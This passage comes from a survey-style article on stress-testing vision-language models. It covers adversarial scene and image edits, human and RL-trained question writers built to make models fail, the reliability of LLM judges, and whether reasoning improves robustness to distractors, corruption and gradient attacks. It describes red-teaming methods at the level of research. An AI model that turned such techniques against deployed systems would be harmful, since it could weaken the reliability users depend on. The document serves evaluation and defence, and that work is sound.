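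The factor of 10 is less precise than the factor of 1.6, because each random run for Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 540 scenes, and 1.5% of those is only about eight failures. But the results were fairly stable between runs, and the guided search found more than 80 such failures in a similar number of scenes.

The oracle also changes which system looks best. GPT-5-Chat had the highest failure rate of the four stronger systems under the strict oracle, but the lowest at 0.8 with the guided search. Its most common mistake, describing a happy driver as serious, accounted for 43% of its errors in the guided search. That mistake lowers the score by only 0.05, but the strict oracle counts it the same as overlooking a child. The mistake may partly reflect how clearly the rendered face shows happiness.

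The other systems in the table, apart from MoonDream2, most often misjudged which way the child seat was facing. In the guided search, they also frequently missed the suitcase. Each mistake has a weight of 0.10, so together they reach the 0.8 threshold.

A method can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure, so Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing scenes by visual similarity and counted how many groups each method reached. For GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search and random testing both reached every group. The search spread its failures slightly more evenly across the groups, so it did not simply repeat one failure, but by this measure it found no weaknesses that random testing had missed completely. The measure is rough, since two pictures can look alike and cause different mistakes.

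The search might also have picked up mistakes that the VLM made only by chance. When the researchers repeated the same inputs, more than 90% of the outputs were consistent, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the failures. They also recreated some of the scenes in a real car, where the system they tested usually gave the same answers.

Sorokin and Friedl ran a second version in which the VLM described the scene in its own words. A description counted as a failure if it was not similar enough to a template. The guided search again found more failures, but at the strictest thresholds every description failed, mostly because the wording differed. These failure rates are therefore much weaker evidence of mistakes than those for multiple-choice questions.

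### From rendered scenes to photographs

A photograph has no scene graph that a program can edit and render again, but generative models can achieve a similar effect. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut the main object out of a single photograph. One model fills in the background behind the object, and another estimates the object's 3D shape. The search can then rotate, shift or resize the object before a third model blends it back into the picture with suitable shadows.

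Six numbers describe each change: three angles, two shifts and a size. The search draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution over these numbers, moves the distribution towards the candidates with the best scores, and draws again. Part of the score measures how poorly the picture matches its correct label, according to an image-text encoder. The rest comes from a model that Ruan and colleagues trained on 120,000 rated images to rate how natural a picture looks. Without this second part, the search often produced distorted objects, so a VLM's mistake might have come from the distortion instead of the new position.

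GPT-4o's performance fell by almost half in the worst cases when it described the resulting pictures or answered questions about them. The search had not used GPT-4o's answers, so these failures transferred from the encoder, as many pixel attacks do. A search that used the VLM's answers might find more failures.

Another approach is to describe the change in words and have an image editor make it. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses a language model to propose changes to the background, the weather, or an object's material and colour. An image editor applies them, and the search measures how close the classifier is to choosing a wrong label. The language model is then told which proposals worked best and writes new ones. The search also combines successful changes, and a final check rejects pictures that look unnatural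 or no longer show the original object.

With at most 100 queries per photograph, the method fooled eight image classifiers between 77.9% and 97.7% of the time. Successful searches took about 6 to 14 queries on average. Song and colleagues also applied edits found with one classifier, without further searching, to new images of the same kinds of object. Eleven classifiers mislabelled an average of 43.4% of these images, compared with 31.1% when the edits came from a simpler, less guided version of the method. Both figures seem to include images that the classifiers would have mislabelled without the edits, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure.

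All of these targets were classifiers that choose one label for the main object, not VLMs. The method also relies on their confidence scores, which closed VLMs often do not provide. Using such edits for VQA would also mean rechecking the correct answer to each question after every change. Adding snow to a scene with a dog does not change the label "dog", but it may change the answer to "What is the dog standing on?"

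## Questions written to make a model fail

An adversary can also leave the image unchanged and search for questions that the model answers incorrectly. This works with any photograph. But without a scene graph, no program can calculate the correct answers, so a person or another model has to judge whether the tested model was wrong.

### People as adversaries

In 2021, two research groups paid online workers to write such questions. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, built a test set called AdVQA from photographs in COCO, the collection that VQA v2 also uses. Their workers attacked MoViE+MCAN, the model that had won the 2020 VQA Challenge. The work had three stages:

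1. **Collection.** A worker looked at a photograph, typed a question and saw the model's answer. The worker continued until the model seemed to be wrong or until they had tried ten questions, and could skip a photograph after three.
2. **Validation.** Two other workers judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third worker settled disagreements.
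3. **Answers.** Ten workers answered each remaining question or marked it as unanswerable.

The workers wrote 75,669 questions and claimed to have fooled the model with 33,074 of them. Validation removed about 14% of these, leaving 28,522. Sheng and colleagues report an average of 5.25 tries and just under four minutes per validated success. (The totals imply only about 2.7 questions per success, so they must have calculated the average number of tries in some other way.)

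| | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers attacked | 73.6% | 10.3% |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained with another random seed | 71.4% | 26.6% |
| UNITER-Large | 73.6% | 26.9% |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.7% | 33.5% |
| BERT, which receives only the question | 39.5% | 26.9% |
| People | 80.8% | 91.2% |

The attacked copy of the model was bound to score badly because the test contains only questions it got wrong. It scored above zero because the ten people who answered sometimes disagreed, and its answer could match some of theirs. On a sample of questions where all ten agreed, its accuracy was about 0.1%.

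The other copy has the same design but started its training from different random numbers. It scored 16 points higher, which suggests that many of the questions fooled the attacked copy because of its own quirks. Sheng and colleagues offer another possible explanation: they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best saved version of every model except the attacked copy. This probably accounts for little of the difference, since even training VisualBERT, another of the tested models, directly on those questions raised its score by only 4.4 points.

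Most of the difficulty carried over to the other copy, whose accuracy was 45 points lower on AdVQA than on VQA v2. AdVQA has more questions with numerical answers (42%, compared with 12%) and fewer yes/no questions, but this explains only a small part of the drop. Judging from the copy's published scores for each question type, its accuracy on AdVQA would still be only about 32% if AdVQA had the same mix of question types as VQA v2.

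BERT did as well as the other copy without seeing any images, partly because the workers chose questions to fool a model that used the image. On yes/no questions, the other copy got 52.7% right, while always answering "no" would have scored 62.3%. People scored 91.2%, so most of the questions had a clear answer.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, tried to avoid questions that exploit the quirks of one model. For each question, their system randomly picked one of three models to answer (LXMERT or one of two sizes of UNITER). They collected 243,000 questions in three rounds and retrained the models on the earlier questions before each new round. Workers needed an average of 1.6 tries and about a minute to fool a model, compared with 5.25 tries in AdVQA. However, the models' error rates after checking were nearly identical, at 38.1% for Li and colleagues and 37.7% for AdVQA.

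With standard training data, the three attacked models scored between 18.8% and 20.6% on the new test set, compared with 72–74% on VQA v2. BUTD, an older model that workers had not attacked, scored 19.7%, so unlike in AdVQA, the attacked models did no worse than the unattacked one. One reason is that each question had to fool only one of the three models, and in later rounds that model was a retrained version. Adding the questions from all three rounds to the training data raised the smaller UNITER's accuracy only from 18.8% to 24.1%.

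Li and colleagues also compared the workers with programs that automatically reword existing questions. One program, Textfooler, made about 40 tries per question and fooled the model 1.4% of the time. Another succeeded 88.6% of the time, but it attempted only questions with more than ten words, which were about 5% of the total. The rewording sometimes changed the correct answer, so some of the apparent failures were not mistakes. The workers also had an easier task, because they could ask anything about the image, while the programs were supposed to preserve the meaning of a given question.

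### Training a model to ask the questions

In 2026, two research groups replaced the workers with a VLM that learns which questions to ask. Both used COCO photographs and left the tested model unchanged during the search.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingRL*, took the idea from fuzz testing, in which software testers feed a program large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to question Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family. The questioner receives a photograph, one of 24 skills to test, such as colour or counting, and one of eight roles, which are mostly styles of question. One role adds negation, for example, and another asks what would happen if something in the scene changed. The training works as follows:

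1. The questioner learns the required format and the roles from synthetic examples.
2. It writes several questions about the same photograph and skill, using different roles.
3. The tested model answers them. A judge gives each question a score of 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right, and −1 if the question is unanswerable.
4. The questions with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, q⁺ and q⁻.
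5. Training makes the questioner more likely to write q⁺ and less likely to write q⁻. The process then repeats from step 2.

Step 5 uses a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(q⁺)/π₀(q⁺)) − log(π(q⁻)/π₀(q⁻))]).

π(q) is the probability that the current questioner would write question q, and π₀(q) is the same probability for the questioner after step 1. σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when training increases the probability of q⁺ by a larger factor than that of q⁻. Another term keeps the questioner from changing too much. Both questions in a pair are about the same photograph and skill, so the questioner learns which roles and wordings cause mistakes rather than which photographs are hard.

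GPT-4o judges each answer five times. The system accepts its verdict if at least four runs agree and the reported confidence is at least 90% in every run in the majority. Otherwise, a person decides. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 88.1% of the high-confidence cases and 61.1% of the others, so a person would disagree with about one in eight of the verdicts accepted automatically.

Over four rounds, the tested model's accuracy fell from 86.58% to 65.53%. People graded the answers in the final evaluation, so GPT-4o's mistakes could affect what the questioner learned but not the final score directly. The annotators judged 7.75% of the questions unanswerable. The paper attributes the final error rate of 34.47% to GPT-4o, apparently by mistake. The figure exactly matches Qwen2.5-VL-32B's error rate, and another table lists GPT-4o's accuracy on the trained questioner's questions as 83.86%.

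Other models also made mistakes on these questions, with Qwen3-VL-32B scoring 73.78% and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scoring 67.45%. The published table does not include these models' scores on questions from an untrained questioner, so it does not show how much harder training made the questions. After the fourth round, accuracy kept falling for Qwen2.5-VL-32B but stopped falling, and sometimes recovered, for the other models. The questioner had begun to specialise in one model's weaknesses, as the AdVQA workers apparently had, so Xu and colleagues used the version from round four.

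The tested models often changed their answer when the wording of a question changed from "closer to you" to "closer to the camera". They also tended to say "yes" too often, and they counted much less accurately when there were more than five objects.

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, gave their questioner more freedom. It receives a photograph, without a skill or a role, and usually writes two questions. Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, acts as the judge. It first checks that each question is grammatical, asks only one thing, requires the image and has an unambiguous answer. It then decides whether the tested model answered correctly. The questioner's reward for each question is

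R = a × (d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V).

V is 1 if the question is valid, and C is 1 if the answer is correct; otherwise each is 0. The constants a and b set the sizes of the reward and the penalty. A valid question receives a reward of a × (d₁ + d₂) if the model answers it incorrectly and no reward if the model answers it correctly. An invalid question receives a penalty of b.

The terms d₁ and d₂ reward variety. The first, d₁, is 1 minus the question's similarity in meaning to the closest earlier question that the model got wrong on the same photograph. The second, d₂, is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words. If nine recorded questions begin with "How many", the next such question has a d₂ of 0.1. For each photograph, the questioner writes several sets of questions, and training makes the sets with above-average rewards more likely.

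Without the terms d₁ and d₂, the tested model got 66.7% of the valid questions wrong, but the questioner relied on a few templates, such as "How many". With both, the failure rate was 47.6% and the questions were much more varied.

The next table compares several methods with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both the questioner and the tested model. ConMe is an earlier method that bases its second question on the model's first answer. In expert iteration, the questioner repeatedly trains on its own successful questions.

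| Questioner | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 103 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
| Reinforcement learning after training on questions from existing benchmarks | 86.7% | 50.7% | 109 |

The 126 and 109 are numbers of skills, although Jain and colleagues' conclusion describes them as numbers of failures. A VLM listed the skills that each valid question required, and the researchers grouped similar skills and counted the groups with more than 20 questions. A skill counts even if the tested model answered every question about it correctly. The untrained questioner, which is the baseline, covered 109 skills, as did the questioner with the highest failure rate.

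The first two columns give a better idea of how many failures each method found. Out of every 100 questions, reinforcement learning produced about 40 valid ones that the model got wrong, compared with about 34 for expert iteration and about 27 for the untrained questioner.

The failure rate rose steadily during training. Early questions were short and named objects directly, while later ones identified them by details such as surface texture. Stronger models failed less often. With the same 3-billion-parameter questioner, the failure rate was 44.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 29.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A separate 7-billion-parameter questioner raised the rate for Qwen3-VL-8B to 39.0%. Signs and logos remained difficult for all three tested models. None of these models had more than about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading VLMs.

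### When the judge is wrong

If the judge marks a correct answer as wrong, the search records a failure that never happened. Jain and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, to calculate the final results, and compared its verdicts with five human judgments per example. Gemini and the human judges agreed 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the tested model had failed.

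The paper describes the 75% agreement as strong, but when about half the answers are wrong, two judges deciding at random would agree about half the time. If the checked answers were representative, the reported failure rate of 47.6% could actually be anywhere from about 23% to 73%, depending on the direction of the disagreements. Jain and colleagues say their human study confirms that the improvement over the other methods is real, but the 75% figure alone would not establish this.

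The effect of a judge's mistakes also depends on how good the tested model is. Suppose the model's true error rate is e. The judge catches a share s of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share f of the right ones. Then

measured failure rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f.

A judge with fixed error rates becomes less useful as models improve, because a larger share of the failures it records are false. For example, a judge might mark 95% of wrong answers (s) and 5% of correct answers (f) as failures. If the tested model is wrong 40% of the time, the measured failure rate is 41%, and about 7% of the recorded failures are false. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time, the measured rate is 9.5%, and half of the recorded failures are false.

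Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the measured rate. Testers estimate s and f from a sample of answers that people have also judged, then calculate

e = (measured failure rate − f) / (s − f).

A calibration sample can correct the overall failure rate, but it does not identify which failures are the judge's mistakes. The judge may also make more mistakes on some models than on others, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers justify using one calibration sample for several models. The same problem can arise when comparing questioners, because a trained questioner's questions may also be harder for the judge.

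Research on models that train on their own questions suggests that answer labels can become less accurate when questions are written to confuse a model. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a questioner for writing questions on which another copy of the same VLM gave inconsistent answers, and used that copy's most common answer as the correct one. Over three rounds, the estimated accuracy of these labels fell from 72% to 65% and then 61%. Labels from an independent judge might lose accuracy more slowly, because *VisPlay*'s labels came from the same model that the questioner was trained to confuse.

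In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026), people checked the labels of 500 model-written questions and found that 18% of the labels from a model judge and 24% of those chosen by majority vote were wrong. Heakl and colleagues instead generate questions in a similar way to CLEVR. A VLM turns the image into a structured record, fixed programs use the record to write questions and calculate the answers, and the VLM checks each fact that the programs used. People judged 94% of these answers correct. Mistakes remain possible because, unlike a CLEVR scene graph, the record is a model's interpretation of the image.

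Even labels from human annotations can produce many false failures. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), Qi and Wang, two of the FuzzingRL researchers, generated millions of pairs of yes/no questions from existing annotations of photographs and collected those that Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to get wrong. One of the two then inspected 100 of these apparent failures. The model was clearly wrong in 45 cases, the label was wrong in 37, and 18 were ambiguous.

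Searching for a model's failures raises the share of questions with wrong labels, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Qi and Wang had three VLMs answer the questions without seeing the labels, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels. Among pairs they had drawn without regard to the tested model's answers, this filter kept 88.7% of those the model had apparently got right and only 45.6% of those it had apparently got wrong.

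The filter kept 35 of the 100 inspected cases, and 30 of those 35 were clear model errors. It removed all but one of the wrong labels, but also 15 of the 45 clear model errors. In 12 of those 15 cases, most of the judges contradicted a label, perhaps because they had made the same mistake as the tested model. The filter may do somewhat worse on new cases because Qi and Wang calibrated it on these 100.

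Judges can miss far more than this when answers are longer. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-4o detected only 7% of the invented content that people had found in VLMs' descriptions of scientific figures. A questioner that relied on such a judge would receive no reward for most of these failures and might stop writing questions that cause them.

### How people and trained questioners compare

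None of these studies had people and a trained questioner attack the same model, so their success rates are hard to compare. About 38% of the AdVQA workers' questions produced a validated failure. Jain and colleagues' questioner had a success rate of about 40%, but it attacked a much newer kind of model, and the failures it produced had less human checking.

People take more time per question than a trained question-writing model. At just under four minutes each, AdVQA's 28,522 successful questions took about 1,800 hours of work, not counting validation or the roughly 285,000 answers. A trained model can write more questions with little extra work, but someone first has to train it, usually to target a particular model. Human checking also limits the time saved, since Xu and colleagues still needed people to settle uncertain cases during training and to grade the final answers.

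Both people and trained questioners tend to repeat the types of question that make a model fail, especially counting questions. In samples of Li and colleagues' questions, the share that involved counting rose from 23% in the first round to 35% in the third. Jain and colleagues could reduce this tendency by changing the reward, while the AdVQA workers earned a bonus for each validated success, whatever its type. It is unclear which approach produces more variety, because the studies measured it differently. Xu and colleagues measured only the share of questions about each photograph that were distinct, and their trained questioner scored 91.5%, slightly below the 95.8% of an untrained 72-billion-parameter model.

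The evidence for validity is strongest for human-written questions. At least two other workers approved each AdVQA question, and ten more then answered it. Gemini classified about 17% of the questions from Jain and colleagues' questioner as invalid, and its classifications differed from people's a fifth of the time. Some questions that passed are also rather unnatural. One is about a traffic light immediately to the left of a train and "south-west" of a stop sign. A careful person could probably work out what it means, but few users would ask it.

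## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes visual models more robust

Many current VLMs write out intermediate steps before they answer. This might make them more robust, because a model can use these steps to recount objects, check its answer against the rest of the picture, and correct mistakes. But each step builds on the ones before it, so a model that relies on a misleading detail early may use the remaining steps to support a wrong answer.

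There are two ways to make a model reason more, and they may affect its robustness differently. Developers can train the model to reason, often by rewarding correct answers to hard problems, which changes its parameters and possibly the way it uses images. Users can also make an existing model reason for longer at test time, without changing its parameters, by asking it to work step by step or by choosing a higher effort setting.

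### True but irrelevant details

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether extra details in an image mislead reasoning models. Its benchmark, Distract-Bench, adds information that is true and easy to read but irrelevant to the question. In one example, the image shows three waves, A, B and C, and the model must say which has the highest amplitude. The answer is A, but an added label correctly marks C as the wave with the highest frequency. Four of the eight models whose answers appear in the paper chose C.

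The researchers started with 800 questions from three existing benchmarks, two on mathematics (MathVista and MathVision) and one on academic subjects (MMMU). People added distracting details to 100 of the images by hand. For each remaining image, GPT-5.5 received three similar handmade examples and wrote an editing instruction, which an image generator carried out. Experts then checked every image and removed those in which the added detail was false or affected the answer, leaving 506. The prompt for GPT-5.5 suggested bright red annotations and asked for the wrong answer that each one might produce. The added details therefore resemble deliberate traps more than the clutter of an ordinary photograph.

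To isolate the effect of training, Sun and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same architecture. Five of the reasoning models are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and another is the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B. All the models received the same open-ended prompt, so the ordinary ones could also write out their reasoning.

| Model | Trained for reasoning | Original images | With added details | Drop in points |
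|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| MMR1 | Yes | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| MM-Eureka | Yes | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 |
| R1-OneVision | Yes | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Vision-R1 | Yes | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 |
| OpenVLThinker | Yes | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Yes | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
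| GPT-5 | Yes | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

Every reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart lost more accuracy than that counterpart. GPT-5 has no such counterpart. It lost less accuracy than GPT-4o, but the two differ in far more than reasoning, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training for reasoning.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference between a drop of 1.2 points and one of 4.0 is about 14 questions. Sun and colleagues also took the questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly on the original image, and measured how many each model still answered correctly. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the ordinary model's advantage is clearly larger than chance over R1-OneVision and Vision-R1, borderline over OpenVLThinker and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and within the range of chance over MM-Eureka and MMR1. The comparisons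 are also not independent, because five of the six use the same ordinary model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If it happened to do well on these particular images, all five reasoning models would look worse.

At least one item also seems to be labelled with the wrong answer. It shows the graph of a constant function and asks whether the function is even, meaning that it has the same value at x and −x. The added note restricts the graph to x ≥ 0. A function defined only there is not even, so the note changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Almost all the models shown for this example answered "no", several of them for this reason. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ignored the note and answered "yes", which the benchmark counts as correct. If there are many such items, part of the measured effect comes from marking models wrong when they read the image carefully.

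### Whether the details enter the reasoning

A model might fail on an altered image for reasons unrelated to the added detail, such as small changes the image generator made elsewhere. Sun and colleagues therefore checked whether each model's output mentioned the detail and compared correct answers with wrong ones.

| Model | Correct answers that mention the detail | Wrong answers that mention the detail | Share of all answers that are wrong and mention it |
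|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7% | 33.8% | 8.9% |
| Vision-R1 | 12.0% | 32.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.0% | 50.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 32.2% | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 9.1% | 53.4% | 11.3% |

All ten models mentioned the detail more often when they were wrong. In some of the published examples, the detail clearly caused the mistake. In one, the models were shown a chart of the stages of a night's sleep and asked how many complete sleep cycles it contains. After the editors marked "5 REM periods" in red, six of the eight models answered 5, and most of them gave the number of REM periods as their reason.

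Sun and colleagues call the last column the harmful reference rate, but a wrong answer that mentions the detail was not necessarily wrong because of it. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, yet 8.3% of its answers were wrong and mentioned the detail. It probably got many of those questions wrong on the original images too. Hard questions may also lead a model to describe more of the picture, including the added part. A stricter test would count how often a model switched from the correct answer to the wrong answer that the detail was designed to produce. Sun and colleagues do not report this count, although GPT-5.5 wrote down the intended wrong answer for each of its edits.

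The mentions also don't explain all the differences between models. Vision-R1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both mentioned the details in 19.0% of their answers, but Vision-R1 lost nearly five more points of accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fits the theory better. It mentioned the details about as often as the ordinary version overall, but a larger share of its mentions came in wrong answers.

### Blur, noise and resizing

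Unlike irrelevant details, blur and noise make the visual evidence harder to see. Sun and colleagues applied 20 corruptions, ranging from fog to a blank image, to about 15,000 questions from eight benchmarks. They again took the questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly on clean images. In 91.1% of these cases, both models stayed correct or both became wrong after the corruption. Two unrelated models that each kept 86% of their correct answers would agree about 76% of the time. Reasoning models therefore seem to inherit much of their response to corruption from the models they build on.

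The 91.1% figure cannot be compared directly with the Distract-Bench results because they come from different questions. On the original versions of the 506 Distract-Bench images, the pairs agreed at similar rates under corruption (84.5%) and with added details (82.3%). Under corruption, the reasoning models kept about as many of their correct answers as the ordinary models, with an average difference of 0.3 points, but with added details they kept 5.9 points fewer.

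Training for reasoning can still raise accuracy on corrupted images, depending on the task. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 14.1 points higher than the ordinary version on clean images from MMMU, and 11.6 points higher on corrupted ones. On the chart questions in ChartQA, corruption reduced its lead from 6.7 points to 0.3. Reasoning probably helps less when the answer depends on details that corruption obscures.

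*VLM-RobustBench* provides a more detailed comparison of two sizes of Qwen3-VL, each in three forms: the ordinary model answering directly, the same model told to reason step by step, and the separately trained thinking version. The questions come from MMBench, where models depend heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, where they depend on it less. The average drops for direct answers in this table are calculated from other published averages.

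| Model | MMBench, clean | Average drop in points | MMMU-Pro, clean | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answer | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| 4B, step by step | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| 4B, thinking version | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct answer | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| 8B, step by step | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| 8B, thinking version | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

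Telling the ordinary model to reason step by step made it lose more accuracy under corruption in all four comparisons. On MMBench, it also slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. On MMMU-Pro, it raised the larger model's accuracy by more than corruption lowered it. The thinking versions were the most accurate on average even after corruption, but they lost less accuracy than the ordinary model answering directly in only one of the four comparisons.

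The thinking version lost more on MMMU-Pro partly because it scored higher to begin with. The ordinary 8B model scored 35.2% with clean images and about 24% with none, so removing the images lowered its score by only about 11 points. The thinking version presumably got more out of the images, so it had more to lose when they were corrupted. Severe upsampling, a resizing operation that was the most damaging corruption overall, lowered its score by 23.1 points to 26.9%, leaving it barely ahead of the ordinary model, which fell to about 26.3%.

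### Mild and severe distortions

How bad a distortion looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it hurts a model. Mild glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels, reduced accuracy on MMBench by an average of 8.1 points across the nine ordinary models in *VLM-RobustBench*. Severe darkening reduced it by only 1.6 points. Severe JPEG compression cost the ordinary Qwen models just 0.3 points, while turning the image upside down cost the nine models an average of 10.3. (Some of that may be legitimate, since turning an image over can change the answer to a question about position.)

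The researchers suggest that the cause is how most vision encoders process images. The encoder divides the image into small patches, and a distortion that moves or warps their contents produces patches unlike those in its training data. Darkening and compression leave shapes roughly where they were. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not test other kinds of encoder. The severity labels may also be misleading for some corruptions. Glass blur lowered the Qwen models' scores by 7.0 points at the mild setting but only 4.1 at the severe one, so the "severe" version may not be harder to read. The contrast between glass blur and darkening holds regardless of which glass blur setting is harder.

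If the damage happens in the encoder, longer reasoning is unlikely to repair it, because the model reasons from image tokens that are already distorted. Results for the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL fit this explanation. Severe upsampling was also the corruption that hurt them most on MMBench. It lowered the 8B thinking version's score by 30.8 points and the ordinary 8B model's by 30.2.

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven VLMs on chemistry and mathematics questions while gradually blurring, rotating, cropping or reducing the contrast of the images. They conclude that accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict robustness. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored about 58% on clean images from one chemistry test, but corruption lowered Claude's average to 43.6% and Gemini's only to 53.5%.

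This is weak evidence about individual models. On another chemistry test, Claude Opus 4.7 got every question wrong with clean images but scored 13.6% when parts of the images were missing. Rehman and Shafique argue that the score of zero is not an implementation error, partly because it recurred in later runs. But those runs used the same prompts and the same program for extracting answers, so a fault in either would also have recurred. The published percentages are also consistent with a test of only 46 questions. *BRUCE* did not compare reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, so it cannot show whether reasoning helped.

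Rehman and Shafique also classified the errors that appeared as they cropped more of each image. The largest category, about a third of the errors, was failures of symbolic reasoning, such as mistakes in calculations or chains of inference. But cropping can remove the information needed to answer. A model that can no longer see part of a molecule may reason correctly from what remains and still be wrong, so these errors do not show that its reasoning was faulty.

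### More reasoning on ordinary images

The clearest evidence on test-time reasoning comes from Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of easy questions in families of four. Its main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four runs, though the benchmark does not add noise or distractions. Kelly and colleagues ran 21 models at different effort settings.

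More reasoning effort usually raised this score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with almost no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that gain. But the benefit varied widely, even between models from the same company. GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 to 20 points at low effort, while GPT-6 Astra lost 2.5 and Gemini 4 Neon had no measurable loss.

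The benefit was much smaller for images. These are the results for Gemini 4 Carbon:

| Type of task | Low effort | High effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 |

Extra reasoning closed 94% of the gap to a perfect score on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 9% on the visual ones, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the difference. The 3.1-point gain on the visual tasks is equivalent to fewer than two of the 51 task families and could be due to chance.

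The models' mistakes help to explain this. Across the 18 models in the main results, the most common causes of wrong answers were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses. If a model sees only six keys in a bunch of seven, reasoning longer about that count will not reveal the seventh. The model needs to look at the image again, and the models tested had no tools for cropping or enlarging it. The result therefore does not rule out that reasoning would help more if a model could use it to decide where to zoom in.

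The length of a model's reasoning was also a poor predictor of its visual reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on the visual tasks, 90.2%, and averaged 204 reasoning tokens per prompt over the whole benchmark. Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775 tokens and scored 47.9%, so its much longer reasoning did not make up for weaker perception. Companies count these tokens differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable, and the models differ in many other ways.

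### Robots under noise and gradient attacks

The gradient attacks described earlier are a harder test because the attacker chooses the pixel changes to defeat a particular model. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tried them on three models that control a simulated robot arm. The models receive camera images and an instruction, such as putting an object in a basket, and produce movements. One acts without a reasoning step, one first writes a plan in words, and one repeatedly refines an internal representation that people cannot read.

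| Model | No disturbance | Strong random noise | Gradient attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| Reasoning in words | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| Repeated internal refinement | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

The figures are the share of tasks completed. The model that reasons in words withstood the gradient attack best. Reasoning may have protected it, but the three models also differ in size, from 0.5 to about 7 billion parameters, and in other parts of their design. Under a simpler attack that takes only one gradient step, the model without reasoning did better than the one that reasons in words, completing 83.5% of tasks compared with 55.8%.

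Two further tests each changed how much a single model reasoned. When Trinh and colleagues switched off the written plan, success under random noise fell by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because this model may never have learned to act without a plan, but it gives no sign that the plan protected the model from noise. The researchers also varied the number of refinement steps in the third model. Increasing the steps from 4 to 12 raised success without disturbance from 72.8% to 89.2%, but success under the gradient attack stayed at zero.

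These results are for robot control, and a VLM answering questions might behave differently. But they show that extra computation can improve normal performance without improving robustness.

### How the answer depends on the disturbance

Training for reasoning seems to make some open-weight models less robust to irrelevant details. It is unclear whether long reasoning itself is the cause, because Sun and colleagues did not vary how much a single model reasoned. The training may instead have made the models more inclined to treat everything in an image as relevant to the answer, which often works on mathematics problems. Running one model on the same altered images at several reasoning-effort settings would help separate these explanations.

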